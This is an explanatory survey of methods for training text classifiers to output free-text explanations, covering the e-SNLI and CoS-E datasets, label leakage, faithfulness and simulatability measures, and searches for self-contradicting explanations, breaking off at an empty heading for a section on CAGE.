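# Training models to predict labels and explain them in free text, and the problem of label leakage

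## Four ways to train on labels and explanations, and what it means for a label to leak

Text classification means giving a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A classifier normally outputs only the label. In the late 2010s, researchers in natural language processing began training models to also write a sentence or two saying why the label fits, which they call a free-text explanation or a rationale. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) names two aims behind this work: to teach models to explain their own decisions, and to make them more accurate by giving them the extra information in human explanations.

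Label leakage makes both aims harder to achieve. It occurs when a model learns to pick the answer out of the explanation while learning little about the text it is supposed to classify. This can happen because the people who write the training explanations usually know the right answer, and a sentence that justifies a known answer tends to give it away. How much leakage occurs depends partly on how researchers set up the training.

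### Two tasks

Most of the early experiments use one of two tasks. The first is natural language inference, in which the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. The label is *entailment* if the premise makes the hypothesis true, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* if it does neither. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human explanations to an existing collection of about 570,000 such pairs. In one pair, the premise is "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis is "A man is touching a truck". The label is entailment, and the annotator's explanation is that leaning over the truck implies touching it.

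The second task is answering multiple-choice commonsense questions. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected explanations for a set of these questions and called the dataset CoS-E. One question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

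That sentence also shows why these tasks need free text. An older style of explanation highlights the most important words in the input, but the question doesn't state that a hamburger with friends is a good time. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) points out that highlights leave out at least one step of the reasoning here, which a sentence in ordinary language can supply.

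Labels can leak differently in the two tasks. Natural language inference has the same three labels for every input, so a phrase can become typical of one label across the whole dataset. The choices in the commonsense questions change every time, and "have fun" is an answer to hardly any question but this one.

In both datasets, the annotators could see the gold label (the correct answer recorded in the dataset) while they wrote their explanations. Any model trained on these explanations therefore learns to imitate people who knew the answer, even if the model never receives it.

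### The four arrangements

We write x for the input, y for the label, e for the explanation, and ŷ for a model's predicted label when it needs to be distinguished from the gold label. The explainer is the model, or part of a model, that writes e. The predictor outputs the label. In *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) ran three of the arrangements on the same language model, T5, so one of their examples can illustrate all three. Its premise is that a land rover is driving across a river, and its hypothesis is that a vehicle is crossing a river.

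In *explain-then-predict*, the explainer gets the two sentences and writes "A land rover is a vehicle". The predictor then gets the two sentences and the explanation, and outputs "entailment". In some versions, the predictor gets only the explanation.

In *predict-then-explain*, the predictor first takes the two sentences and outputs "entailment". The explainer then takes the same sentences plus the text "Label: entailment" and writes an explanation to match that label.

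*Joint training*, also called self-rationalization, uses one model to produce both the label and the explanation. Jang and Lukasiewicz's version takes the two sentences, preceded by the word "explain", and generates both outputs together.

The remaining arrangement is *label-conditioned explanation*, where the explainer's input includes a label from any source. If it is the gold label, the explanation is gold-conditioned. *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) presents a model that has no predictor and only generates a justification, given a question about an image and the correct answer.

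### Why order alone does not separate them

It is tempting to think that the big difference is whether the explanation or the label comes first. Probability theory says otherwise. The chain rule splits the joint probability of a label and an explanation in two equally valid ways:

p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

Jang and Lukasiewicz use the joint probability of the label and explanation given the input as the training objective, multiplied over all training examples. The first split gives explain-then-predict, and the second gives predict-then-explain. As a made-up example, suppose "entailment" has probability 0.8 for some input, and a particular explanation has probability 0.3 given that label. Their joint probability is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. In the other order, the explanation might have probability 0.25 given only the input, and "entailment" might have probability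 0.96 given the input and explanation, so the joint probability is again 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24. The order would make no difference to a model that had learned all these probabilities perfectly.

Real systems depart from the identity, and the departures are what distinguish them.

One is to drop something from a step. In Camburu and colleagues' explain-then-predict model, the predictor receives the explanation but not the premise and hypothesis, so it models p(y | e) instead of p(y | x, e). The two are equal only if the explanation contains everything in the input that bears on the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues call this the sufficiency assumption, and they tested it by training predictors on human explanations with and without the input. Adding the input raised accuracy by about one point on e-SNLI (97.67% to 98.72%) and by about twelve on the five-choice version of CoS-E (68.63% to 80.84%).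 The assumption therefore comes closer to holding on e-SNLI, likely because Camburu and colleagues had asked their annotators for explanations that make sense on their own.

Systems also differ in which parameters the two steps share. In a predict-then-explain system with separate models for each step, the explainer has no access to how the predictor reached its label, so it generates a justification for another model's output. Sharing parameters allows a connection between the explanation and how the label was produced, but does not guarantee one.

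The second split needs p(e | x, y), so the explainer must receive a label. During training, the natural choice is the gold label, which is in the dataset. When the system is in use there is no gold label, so the explainer receives the predicted label ŷ instead. In Camburu and colleagues' joint model, for example, the first word of the explanation is the gold label during training and the predicted label at test time.

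A less obvious departure affects only explain-then-predict. Calculating the exact probability of a label would require summing over every explanation the explainer might write, weighting each by its probability: p(y | x) = Σₑ p(e | x) · p(y | x, e). In practice, the system writes one explanation and predicts from that, so one bad sentence can lead to a wrong answer where the system would otherwise have been right.

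The choice of split also matters in practice because explanations are much more expensive to collect than labels. The predictor in predict-then-explain needs no explanations, so it can learn from every labelled example. When Jang and Lukasiewicz kept only a tenth of the e-SNLI explanations, predict-then-explain reached 90.81% accuracy, joint training 87.65% and explain-then-predict 83.87%. Predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict are mathematically the same, and the large gap between them comes from the data each can learn from.

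### Overlapping categories and competing names

The four arrangements can overlap. Camburu and colleagues' joint model fits three of them because it shares an encoder between label and explanation, puts the label first, and conditions on the gold label in training.

Papers also use different names for these methods. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines explain-then-predict as giving the predictor both the input and the explanation. That describes the main version of CAGE, the system Rajani and colleagues built on CoS-E, in which a generated explanation becomes extra input for the classifier. Yet Sun lists CAGE under predict-then-explain, which fits only its secondary version. The survey *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) uses "explain-then-predict" only for predictors that get just the explanation. It puts CAGE in a broad "predict-and-explain"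 group with chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Because the terms vary, it helps to check what the predictor gets as input before comparing results across papers.

Two other naming schemes are common. Rajani and colleagues called an explanation *reasoning* if the explainer works without a label, and *rationalization* if it has one. Hase and colleagues combined that distinction with one between *serial-task* models, where the explanation is an input to a second model that does the task, and *multi-task* models, where one network learns both to do the task and to explain. Wiegreffe and colleagues use arrows between I (input), R (rationale) and O (output).

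| Arrangement | Rajani and colleagues | Hase and colleagues | Wiegreffe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain-then-predict | reasoning | serial-task reasoning (ST-RE) | I→R;R→O, if the predictor lacks the input |
| Predict-then-explain | rationalization | multi-task rationalizing (MT-RA), with shared parameters | no separate name |
| Joint training | no separate name | multi-task (MT-RE, MT-RA) | I→OR |
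| Label-conditioned explanation | rationalization | rationalizing (ST-RA, MT-RA) | no separate name |

### How an explanation gives its label away

An explanation leaks its label if a reader or a model can recover the label from the explanation without seeing the input. The usual test is to train a classifier on explanations alone and measure its accuracy. Camburu and colleagues' classifier was right 96.83% of the time on e-SNLI, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels. Hase and colleagues estimate leakage in human explanations at about 97% for e-SNLI and 85% for CoS-E.

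An explanation leaks the label most directly by naming the answer. Rajani and colleagues found the correct answer in 58% of the explanations in their CoS-E dataset. For one question about what people do with time off work, the answer is "take trips" and the explanation mentions "taking trips".

A second way for a label to leak is through wording typical of one class. Camburu and colleagues noticed that annotators kept using templates. For neutral pairs they wrote that just because the premise holds doesn't mean the hypothesis does, for entailment that the premise "implies" the hypothesis, and for contradiction that it can only be one or the other. These templates reveal the label by their form, without naming it. The researchers filtered out the worst cases, 11% of the dataset, and had people rewrite them. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, argue that clear differences in form remained,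 and that a predictor can find the label just by recognising the form.

The third way a label can leak is by elimination. Rajani and colleagues observed that CoS-E annotators who struggled to say why the right choice was right sometimes explained why the others were wrong. One of their questions is why nobody could understand a drunk man, with the choices "lower standards", "slurred speech" and "falling down". An invented explanation such as "neither falling down nor lower standards makes someone hard to understand" never mentions slurred speech, but it reveals the answer to anyone who has the list of choices.

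A test that looks for only one of these routes will underestimate leakage. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) counts an explanation as leaking only if it contains words that refer to the label, such as "addicted" where the label is addiction. By that definition, 5.6% of the explanations in the expert-annotated test data leak, and 8% in the novice-annotated data. These rates are reassuringly low, but they measure only the first route. The diagnostics in *READER* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-written text, show how much leakage can remain through other routes. A classifier could recover the detector's verdict from its explanations with a score of 0.9997 out of 1, and masking the words for "AI" and "human" lowered the score only to 0.9982.

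The same diagnostics show that the leaked "label" can be either the gold label or the model's prediction. On the texts that the detector got wrong, where its predictions differed from the gold labels, its masked explanations still revealed those predictions with a score of 0.9780. Leakage of the gold label inflates accuracy, while leakage of the prediction interferes with measuring whether an explanation helps anyone understand the model.

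### Cause, symptom and consequence

People use "leakage" for three distinct things: a cause, a symptom and a consequence. The cause is that the explainer had the gold label when writing the explanation. The symptom is that the explanation reveals the label. The consequence is either a score that is too high or a model that was trained on one kind of text but must work with another.

Explanations can reveal the label even when the explainer was not given it. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained an explainer with no label in its input, and a classifier could still recover the gold label from its e-SNLI explanations 89.11% of the time. The explainer had learned habits of wording from the human-written explanations it was trained on. Kumar and Talukdar argue that an explainer must work out the correct label before it can write an explanation for it, so even explain-then-predict resembles a system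 that decides first and justifies afterwards.

It is less clear how often a model sees the label without this changing its explanation. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compares explanations that a model wrote when given the correct label with explanations it wrote without the label. The two sets were about 92% similar in meaning on standard automatic measures. But the comparison covers only cases where the model got the label right unaided, which is where showing it the label should matter least. Two explanations can also be similar because both leak.

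The inflated score is the easier consequence to understand. If a system gets human explanations at test time, and the people who wrote them knew the answer, part of its accuracy comes from them. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, warn that researchers could mistake the work of human labellers for an improvement in the model. Rajani and colleagues called their own test with human explanations "unfair" for this reason, and reported the result only as an upper limit.

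The other consequence is train-test mismatch, where a model learns from text written with knowledge of the gold label and then has to work without that label. Wiegreffe and colleagues found both consequences in one predictor trained on inputs together with human explanations. On the three-choice version of CoS-E, human explanations made it 21.26 points more accurate than a model given only the input. Explanations from the explainer that had no label made it 12.11 points less accurate than the input-only model, because it had learned to rely on explanations written with the label.

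If that account is right, training the predictor on machine-written explanations from the start should help, and it did for Jang and Lukasiewicz. With all the explanation data available, it raised explain-then-predict accuracy from 55.96% to 65.13% on three-choice CoS-E and by about one point on e-SNLI. Predicting the label before explaining it did about as well on both datasets and needed no extra round of generation.

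The problem also affects larger, more recent models. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a language model patient records with the correct outcomes and had it write explanations, then trained other models to predict dementia within five years. They scored the models by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random future patient above a random healthy control (0.5 is guessing). One model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.782 when trained on labels alone, 0.738 when it had to write the explanation before the label, and 0.814 when the same explanations came after the label. That fits the mismatch account, since the explanations were written from the label. But putting the label first also protects the prediction from explanations that are bad for other reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that the mismatch alone caused the lower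 score.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* that, in mathematics, most of the harm came from the instruction to argue towards the answer and little came from the answer being visible.

### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose there are three labels and a predictor that correctly predicts the label from the explanation alone 97% of the time.

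Give it gold-conditioned explanations and it scores 97%. That looks like an excellent classifier, but all the number measures is how well it reads.

Now suppose the explainer is given a first guess instead of the gold label, and the guess is right 80% of the time. When the guess is right, the predictor recovers it from the explanation in 97% of cases, which contributes 0.80 × 0.97 = 0.776 to accuracy. When the guess is wrong, the explanation supports a wrong label, and the predictor can only be right by misreading it. This happens 3% of the time, and if the errors are spread evenly over the other two labels, half of them land on the gold label, which contributes 0.20 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.003. Total accuracy is about 78%.

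So the score falls by 19 points with no change to the predictor. The system also does slightly worse than the 80% it would have got by outputting the first guess and skipping the explanation. This is not a quirk of the numbers. Let a be the accuracy of the first guess, r the rate of correct reading and K the number of labels. Then

accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − r) / (K − 1)

and as long as the first guess is better than chance, this can never exceed a. A predictor that uses an explanation only for its label cannot improve on the guess behind it. To gain anything, it has to use the content of the explanation, or check it against the input.

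The formula also allows a rough check on Kumar and Talukdar's claim that explain-then-predict models implicitly guess the label before explaining it. Wiegreffe and colleagues' classifier was right on 97.67% of human e-SNLI explanations and 89.11% of those from the explainer that wasn't given labels. With these figures, the formula implies that the explainer's guess is right about 91% of the time. Jang and Lukasiewicz's T5 classifier, which is the same size and uses no explanations, scored 90.81%. The calculation assumes that Wiegreffe and colleagues' classifier handles machine-written explanations as well as human ones, which is probably a bit generous. Still, the match is about what one would expect if the explainer chose a label and then wrote an explanation for it.

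### Why a good explanation may leak, and what else to ask of it

A leaking explanation can still be a good one. "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking" is a good explanation of why nobody understood the man in the CoS-E question. It points to slurred speech, which makes it both informative and leaky. Hase and colleagues say they do not regard leakage as a fault in itself, and care more about what information the explanation adds beyond the label. An explain-then-predict system even requires leakage when its predictor lacks the input, because the predictor must then recover the label from the explanation alone.

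Hiding the label doesn't make an explanation better, either. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person". If the premise is that a woman is in the park, this correctly explains both why "A person is in the park" follows and why "There is no person in the park" is a contradiction, so the explanation alone doesn't reveal the label. An annotator could also have explained the contradiction by writing that there must be a person in the park if a woman is there, which is no more true but does reveal the label.

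Leakage is therefore a poor measure of an explanation's quality, for which researchers use other terms. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how far it reflects what actually produced the model's prediction. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model given only the hypothesis got 67% of the labels right, partly because words such as "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. A model could rely on this shortcut and then write "a man cannot sleep while he is running", a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how the model chose its label.

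Comparing a model's explanations with human ones cannot detect this. Hase and colleagues point out that the comparison can even favor explanations that contradict the model's own output. If the gold label is A and the model predicts B, an explanation that argues for A will look more like the human one than an explanation that argues for B.

Faithfulness is hard to observe directly, so many studies measure *simulatability*: how well an observer can predict the model's output, given the input and the explanation. The observer can be a person or another model. Because some outputs are easy to guess from the input alone, the usual measure is the gain from adding the explanation:

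accuracy of predicting ŷ from x and e − accuracy of predicting ŷ from x

Leakage can also inflate this gain. The explanation "the answer is contradiction" would let an observer predict the output every time, so it would receive the highest possible gain while explaining nothing. Hase and colleagues' leakage-adjusted score addresses this by measuring the gain separately for explanations that leak and those that do not.

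## e-SNLI: explaining before or after the label in natural language inference

In 2018, Camburu and colleagues trained two models on the same data, one that predicts a label and then explains it, and another that writes an explanation and then predicts the label from that explanation alone. Predicting first gave slightly more accurate labels, while explaining first gave noticeably better explanations. They concluded that explaining first makes a correct label more trustworthy. That conclusion is much less certain than the measurements, largely because of how people wrote the explanations that both models learned from.

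### How people wrote the explanations

e-SNLI builds on the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), whose premises are photo captions. To explain its roughly 570,000 sentence pairs, Camburu and colleagues hired 6,325 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers saw the premise, the hypothesis and the gold label, and had to say why the pair had that label. They first highlighted the words that mattered most and then wrote an explanation using them.

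The highlighting rules depended on the label. For entailment, workers had to mark at least one word in the premise, and for contradiction at least one word in each sentence. For neutral pairs, they could mark words only in the hypothesis. Camburu explained in the doctoral thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that workers tended to pick out details of the premise that were missing from the hypothesis, even though a pair is neutral because the hypothesis adds something the premise doesn't support. To be complete, an entailment explanation had to justify every part of the hypothesis that wasn't already in the premise, while one good reason was enough for a neutral or contradictory pair.

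To block the worst submissions, checks in the browser required each explanation to have at least three words and not copy either sentence. It also had to use at least half of the highlighted words, plus some others to link them. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the premise and is empty-handed in the hypothesis. The explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." The researchers also asked for explanations that make sense on their own, preferring "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women".

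Some workers pasted the whole premise and hypothesis into a stock phrase. Camburu and colleagues used a list of templates to find these explanations, and workers had to redo the 11% that matched. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, count 56 templates in that list. The filter caught any explanation fewer than ten character edits away from a template, but it did not catch the same stock phrases with only a few key words filled in. In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) list 28 templates that most e-SNLI explanations still follow. Each belongs to a single label: "X is a type of Y" to entailment, "not all X are Y" to neutral, and "X is the opposite of Y" to contradiction.

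Wiegreffe and Marasović don't think this makes the explanations bad. "Not every patient is a man" is a good reason why surgery on a patient may not be surgery on a man. They recommend embracing such structure where it comes naturally to a task, but want dataset creators to document it because it affects models trained on the data.

They are more worried about having too few writers, because a model can pick up the habits of individuals. As evidence, they cite the average of 860 explanations per worker that Camburu and colleagues reported. That must be a misprint, since it would come to more than five million explanations. The thesis puts the average at 86, with a standard deviation of 403. A spread that wide means some workers wrote a great many explanations, so the concern still applies.

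Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 random explanations by hand, with partial credit for incomplete ones, and found an error rate of 9.62%. The rate was highest for entailment pairs, at 19.55%, compared with 7.26% for neutral pairs and 9.38% for contradictions. Workers often gave only one of several necessary reasons. When the hypothesis nearly repeated part of the premise, they tended to just restate it.

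Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) applied a stricter test in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* They translated entailment pairs and their explanations into formal logic and checked whether the hypothesis followed. It did in 62.74% of cases, but half of those arguments contained something redundant, often an explanation that repeated the conclusion. The remaining 37.25% were invalid, although nearly half of these lacked only a plausible assumption that most readers would supply without noticing. If those are not counted as errors, the error rate falls to 19.6%, close to the 19.55% that Camburu and colleagues found by hand grading. The match is probably a coincidence, because Camburu and colleagues counted restatements as errors, while Valentino and colleagues counted them as valid. The sample is also small. Valentino and colleagues describe drawing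 100 examples, but all their e-SNLI percentages are multiples of 1/51, which suggests that they used only 51.

The workers also explained labels that other people had chosen. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) calls an explanation "ecologically valid" only if the same person supplies both the label and the explanation, a standard e-SNLI does not meet. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that a worker who is unsure about the label can offer only a hypothesis or, at worst, a guess. They suggest at least asking workers whether they agree with the label.

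Researchers nonetheless now routinely show models, too, the correct label before they write an explanation. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) compared human explanations, including those from e-SNLI, with model-written ones as worked examples in prompts. They gave the models writing the explanations the gold label to make the comparison with human writers fair. Explanations from a separate language model were competitive with the human ones.

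### PredictAndExplain

PredictAndExplain adds an explainer to an existing classifier called InferSent. An encoder processes the premise and the hypothesis separately and turns each into a list of 4,096 numbers, u and v. The model then combines them into one longer list:

f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v]

Here |u − v| is the size of the difference at each position and u ⊙ v is the product at each position. Both help the model compare the two sentences. A small classifier takes f and outputs the label. A decoder also takes f and generates the explanation one word at a time.

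The decoder also receives the label as the first word of the explanation, such as "contradiction", and continues from there. It receives the gold label in training and the classifier's prediction at test time.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α · L(label) + (1 − α) · L(explanation)

Each loss is larger when the model gives the correct output a lower probability. The explanation loss is a sum over every word in the explanation, so it is much larger than the label loss, and the weight α compensates for that. The researchers tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.6, which gave the most accurate labels on the validation data.

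The resulting model labelled 83.96% of the test pairs correctly, averaged over five runs. InferSent without explanations scored 84.01%. Learning to explain cost essentially nothing in accuracy, but it didn't help either. To judge the explanations, the researchers graded the first 100 test items by hand. The model had the right label for 80 of them, and 34.68% of the explanations for those 80 were correct. (The decimals come from partial credit.)

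They left out the wrongly labelled items because an explanation written to match a wrong label can't be right. In one test pair, three young men in hoods stand in a quiet street facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that they are posing for a picture. The gold label is entailment, but the model predicted neutral and gave a sensible explanation for that label, saying that being in the middle of a street "doesn't mean they are posing for a picture".

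In this design, even a correct explanation may have little to do with the label because, as the thesis notes, the explainer has no access to the classifier's inner workings. On other datasets, the model often predicted the right label but explained it incorrectly. On SICK-E, another inference dataset, it got 53.54% of labels right without further training, and 30.64% of its explanations for those correct labels were correct. On MultiNLI, which covers many genres of speech and writing, it got 57.16% of labels right but only 1.92% of explanations. Most of the explanations on MultiNLI were nonsense or off-topic.

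Training on explanations did have one modest benefit. Camburu and colleagues reused the resulting encoder on ten other language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews. It did significantly better than the original InferSent encoder on four tasks and worse on one. An encoder trained to reproduce its input sentences rather than explanations did worse than the original on six, so the gain probably came from the explanations and not just from adding a text generator.

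The label-first format is still in use: Sun trains models on e-SNLI to output "Contradiction" and then a sentence of explanation.

### ExplainThenPredict

ExplainThenPredict consists of two separately trained networks. The explainer learns to reproduce the human explanation from the premise and hypothesis, without seeing the label. The predictor learns to output the label from the human explanation alone. At test time, the predictor receives the explainer's sentence, although it has never been trained on machine-written text.

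The explainer has two versions. The plain one generates the explanation from f, like the decoder in PredictAndExplain. The other adds attention, which lets the decoder use individual words of the premise and hypothesis as it generates each word.

| Model | Label accuracy | Correct explanations, where the label was right | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent, no explanations | 84.01% | – | – | – |
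| PredictAndExplain | 83.96% | 34.68% | 10.58 | 22.40 |
| ExplainThenPredict, plain | 81.59% | 49.80% | 8.95 | 24.14 |
| ExplainThenPredict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% | 6.10 | 27.58 |

Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the words of the human explanations, so lower is better. BLEU measures overlap with the wording of human explanations. The researchers scored human explanations against each other and got a BLEU of only 22.51. Both versions of ExplainThenPredict scored higher, so the researchers concluded that BLEU was no use here and relied on the hand grading.

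The explanations clearly improve down the table, but it's hard to say how much of this is due to the order of label and explanation. Camburu and colleagues chose the settings of PredictAndExplain for label accuracy alone. They trained the ExplainThenPredict explainers only to explain, and chose their settings by perplexity. This should produce better explanations even if order made no difference. Adding attention, which doesn't change the order, accounts for about 14.5 of the 29.6 points between the worst and best explainers. There was no version of PredictAndExplain with attention to compare.

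The sample is also small. If about 80 explanations counted for each model, the margin of error on each percentage is around ten or eleven points. The gap between 34.68% and 64.27% is too big to be chance, but the gap between 34.68% and 49.80%, the closest comparison to a test of order, is borderline. Samples of this size are common with e-SNLI. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), researchers usually check 50 to 100 explanations by hand because the automatic scores are unreliable.

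### Reading the label off the explanation

The ExplainThenPredict predictor, which takes only an explanation as input, found the right label for 96.83% of human explanations. InferSent, which takes the premise and hypothesis as input, had an accuracy of 84.01%. The label is therefore considerably easier to recover from a worker's explanation of a pair than from the pair itself. Workers had been given the label when they wrote their explanations.

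Camburu and colleagues welcomed this result because it justified a predictor that sees only the explanation, but they cautioned that it might not hold for other datasets. Their example "A woman is a person" can correctly explain either an entailment or a contradiction. If every explanation were like this and the two labels were equally common, even the best possible predictor would be right only half the time.

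Workers could also choose wording that gives the label away, and the thesis reports that such explanations dominate in e-SNLI. The 96.83% therefore reflects how these workers wrote under these instructions, and we shouldn't treat it as a property of explanations in general.

The instructions probably pushed the number up. Asking for self-contained explanations encourages people to include the whole argument, and the highlighting rules steered workers toward a different kind of explanation for each label. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn against treating self-contained explanations as a general requirement just because e-SNLI required them. Camburu et al. attribute the templates to the task and the SNLI data. These causes are hard to separate without a version of the dataset collected under different rules.

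The leak also suggests why explaining first costs some accuracy. The formula from the previous section can estimate how often the explainer had settled on the right label before the predictor came in. For the plain version, with a as that unknown rate:

0.8159 = 0.9683 · a + 0.0317 · (1 − a) / 2

This gives a ≈ 84.0%, or 84.1% for the version with attention. InferSent, which uses no explanations, scored 84.01%. Like the similar calculation in the previous section, and with the same caveat about machine-written explanations, this fits Kumar and Talukdar's argument that explain-then-predict hides a choice of label made before the explanation. If they are right, explaining first lowers accuracy because the predictor misreads about 3% of the explanations.

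A hidden choice of label would also explain why, in the table, attention raised the share of correct explanations by more than 14 points but label accuracy by only 0.12 points. We would expect much better explanations to improve label accuracy at least somewhat if the predictor depended on their content, but we have no reason to expect this if it depends mostly on their form.

In one test item, for example, the premise describes a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis describes a man eating a sandwich. The plain explainer wrote that a person "can not be looking at a medical and a book" at the same time. This explanation is nonsense and scored zero, but "can not ... at the same time" is one of the contradiction templates, and the predictor correctly output "contradiction".

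### Right for the right reasons?

Camburu and colleagues' main claim for ExplainThenPredict is that when it predicts a correct label, we can better trust that "it does so for the right reasons". The best support comes from a test of shortcuts. A model given only the hypothesis can label about two thirds of SNLI correctly. The researchers trained one network to predict labels from the hypothesis alone and another, with the same kind of encoder, to generate explanations from the same input. On the first 100 test items, they counted 66 correct labels and only 6.83 correct explanations. They concluded that shortcuts are about ten times less useful for explaining than for labelling.

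The factor of ten overstates the difference, because random guessing already gets a third of the labels right and almost none of the explanations. The bigger problem is that a good explanation usually has to mention the premise, and a network without the premise has no information that the adult is holding a stick. The test therefore shows that a model needs the premise to explain well, but not that the premise determined the label. A model given both sentences could still predict the label from a shortcut, such as the word "sleeping", and use the premise only to write a correct explanation afterwards.

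The hand grading also counts against the claim. Even with attention, the explanations for correctly labelled items earned only 64.27% of the possible credit. The predictor's only input was the explanation, so in many cases it reached the right label from an explanation that was wrong or incomplete.

The thesis makes more cautious claims. It distinguishes a *correct* explanation, which is a sound argument for the gold label, from a faithful one. It still reports that explaining first gave more correct explanations, but it drops the phrase about right reasons and leaves open whether the explanations reliably indicate how the model decides.

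### Explanations that contradict each other

By then, Camburu and a partly different group of co-authors had found a more direct problem. In *Make Up Your Mind!*, they looked for pairs of inputs that lead the attention version of ExplainThenPredict to give contradictory explanations.

Their method works backwards from the explanation. They first trained a "reverse explainer", which takes a premise and an explanation and generates a hypothesis that could have led to it. Then, for each explanation the original model gave on the test set, they did the following:

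1. Write a list of statements that contradict the explanation, either by removing a "not" or by moving its key words into a template for another label. "Dog is a type of animal" becomes "not all dog are animal", "dog is not animal" and so on.
2. Give each of these statements to the reverse explainer, along with the original premise, to get a new hypothesis.
3. Run the original model on the premise and the new hypothesis.
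4. Count a success if the model's new explanation exactly matches a statement on the list.

In one case, the premise is that a guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that a guy is outside in the snow, the model predicted entailment, with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For the new hypothesis, "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

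Starting from 9,824 test items, the search found 1,044 contradictory pairs, 540 of them distinct. The researchers checked 100 of the distinct pairs by hand and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic. That rate implies about 443 realistic pairs, or 4.51% of the test set.

This likely underestimates how often the model can contradict itself. Step 4 requires an exact match, so a contradiction in slightly different words doesn't count, and the lists in step 1 leave out other ways to contradict an explanation, such as replacing a word with its opposite.

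But such contradictions seem to be rare in normal use. The researchers read the explanations for the first 50 test items, as well as 20 explanations about women and all 16 about snowboarding, and found no contradictions. The model also handled some tricky word swaps. It wrote "Not all birds are a swan" when the hypothesis replaced a bird with a swan, and "A swan is a bird" when it did the reverse.

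The model's explanations were also formulaic. All but 2.6% of the test items had an explanation that either contained a negation that could be removed or matched a template. Some of the templates are very loose ("X is Y" is one of them), so this figure overstates how rigid the writing is. But one would expect contradictions like the one about snowboarding from a model that picks a label first and then fills in that label's template. When the predicted label changed from entailment to contradiction, "is done outside" became "is not done outside", regardless of which was true.

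A contradiction between two explanations shows that there is a fault in the explanations, the model's decisions, or both. The researchers imagine a model that answers questions about a photo of a dog. Asked whether there is an animal, it says yes, because there is a dog. Asked whether there is a husky, it says no, because there is no dog. If the model detected the dog when processing one question and missed it when processing the other, both explanations would be faithful, and the fault would lie in how it makes decisions. Either kind of fault makes it harder to trust a label because of the explanation that came with it.

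Later models have the same weakness. In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) built a faster search that replaces the label templates with simpler edits. It adds or removes a "not", or uses ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, to swap a word for its opposite or an unrelated one. On a model based on T5, the original search took ten days and found contradictions for 2.19% of e-SNLI test items, while the new one took 40 minutes and found them for 12.88%. The rate for Kumar and Talukdar's system was 3.13%. In one contradictory pair, the T5-based model wrote "A dirt bike is a motorbike" for the hypothesis that a man is on a motorbike, and "A dirt bike is not a motorbike" for the hypothesis that he is riding one.

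Models with higher-rated explanations did not reliably produce fewer contradictions. On CoS-E, people rated the T5-based model's explanations above CAGE's, but the search found contradictions for 0.95% of test items with the T5-based model and 0.42% with CAGE. On e-SNLI, the model with the higher ratings also had fewer contradictions. Adding relevant ConceptNet facts to the input helped a little, lowering the T5-based model's contradiction rate from 12.88% to 11.45%. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025) reports similar contradictions in models that answer questions about images, and also finds that outside knowledge reduces them.

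Searching for contradictions only tests whether explanations agree with each other. A more recent method tests whether they mention what changed the model's answer. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), including Camburu, insert a word or phrase into the input and check whether the prediction changes. For example, suppose a model answers that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report in order to be helpful, but changes its answer to "to take credit" when "secretly" is inserted before "stayed late". A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy. If the insertion does not change the answer, the explanation should leave it out.

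They score a model by the correlation between whether an insertion changes its answer and whether its explanation mentions that insertion. On e-SNLI and a dataset of social situations, two language models with 8 billion parameters scored close to zero before any special training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement raised the score to as much as 0.664. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the models to predict which insertions would change their answers, with a correlation above 0.66, but they still struggled to mention those insertions when explaining their answers.

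## CAGE: generated explanations as extra input for commonsense questions

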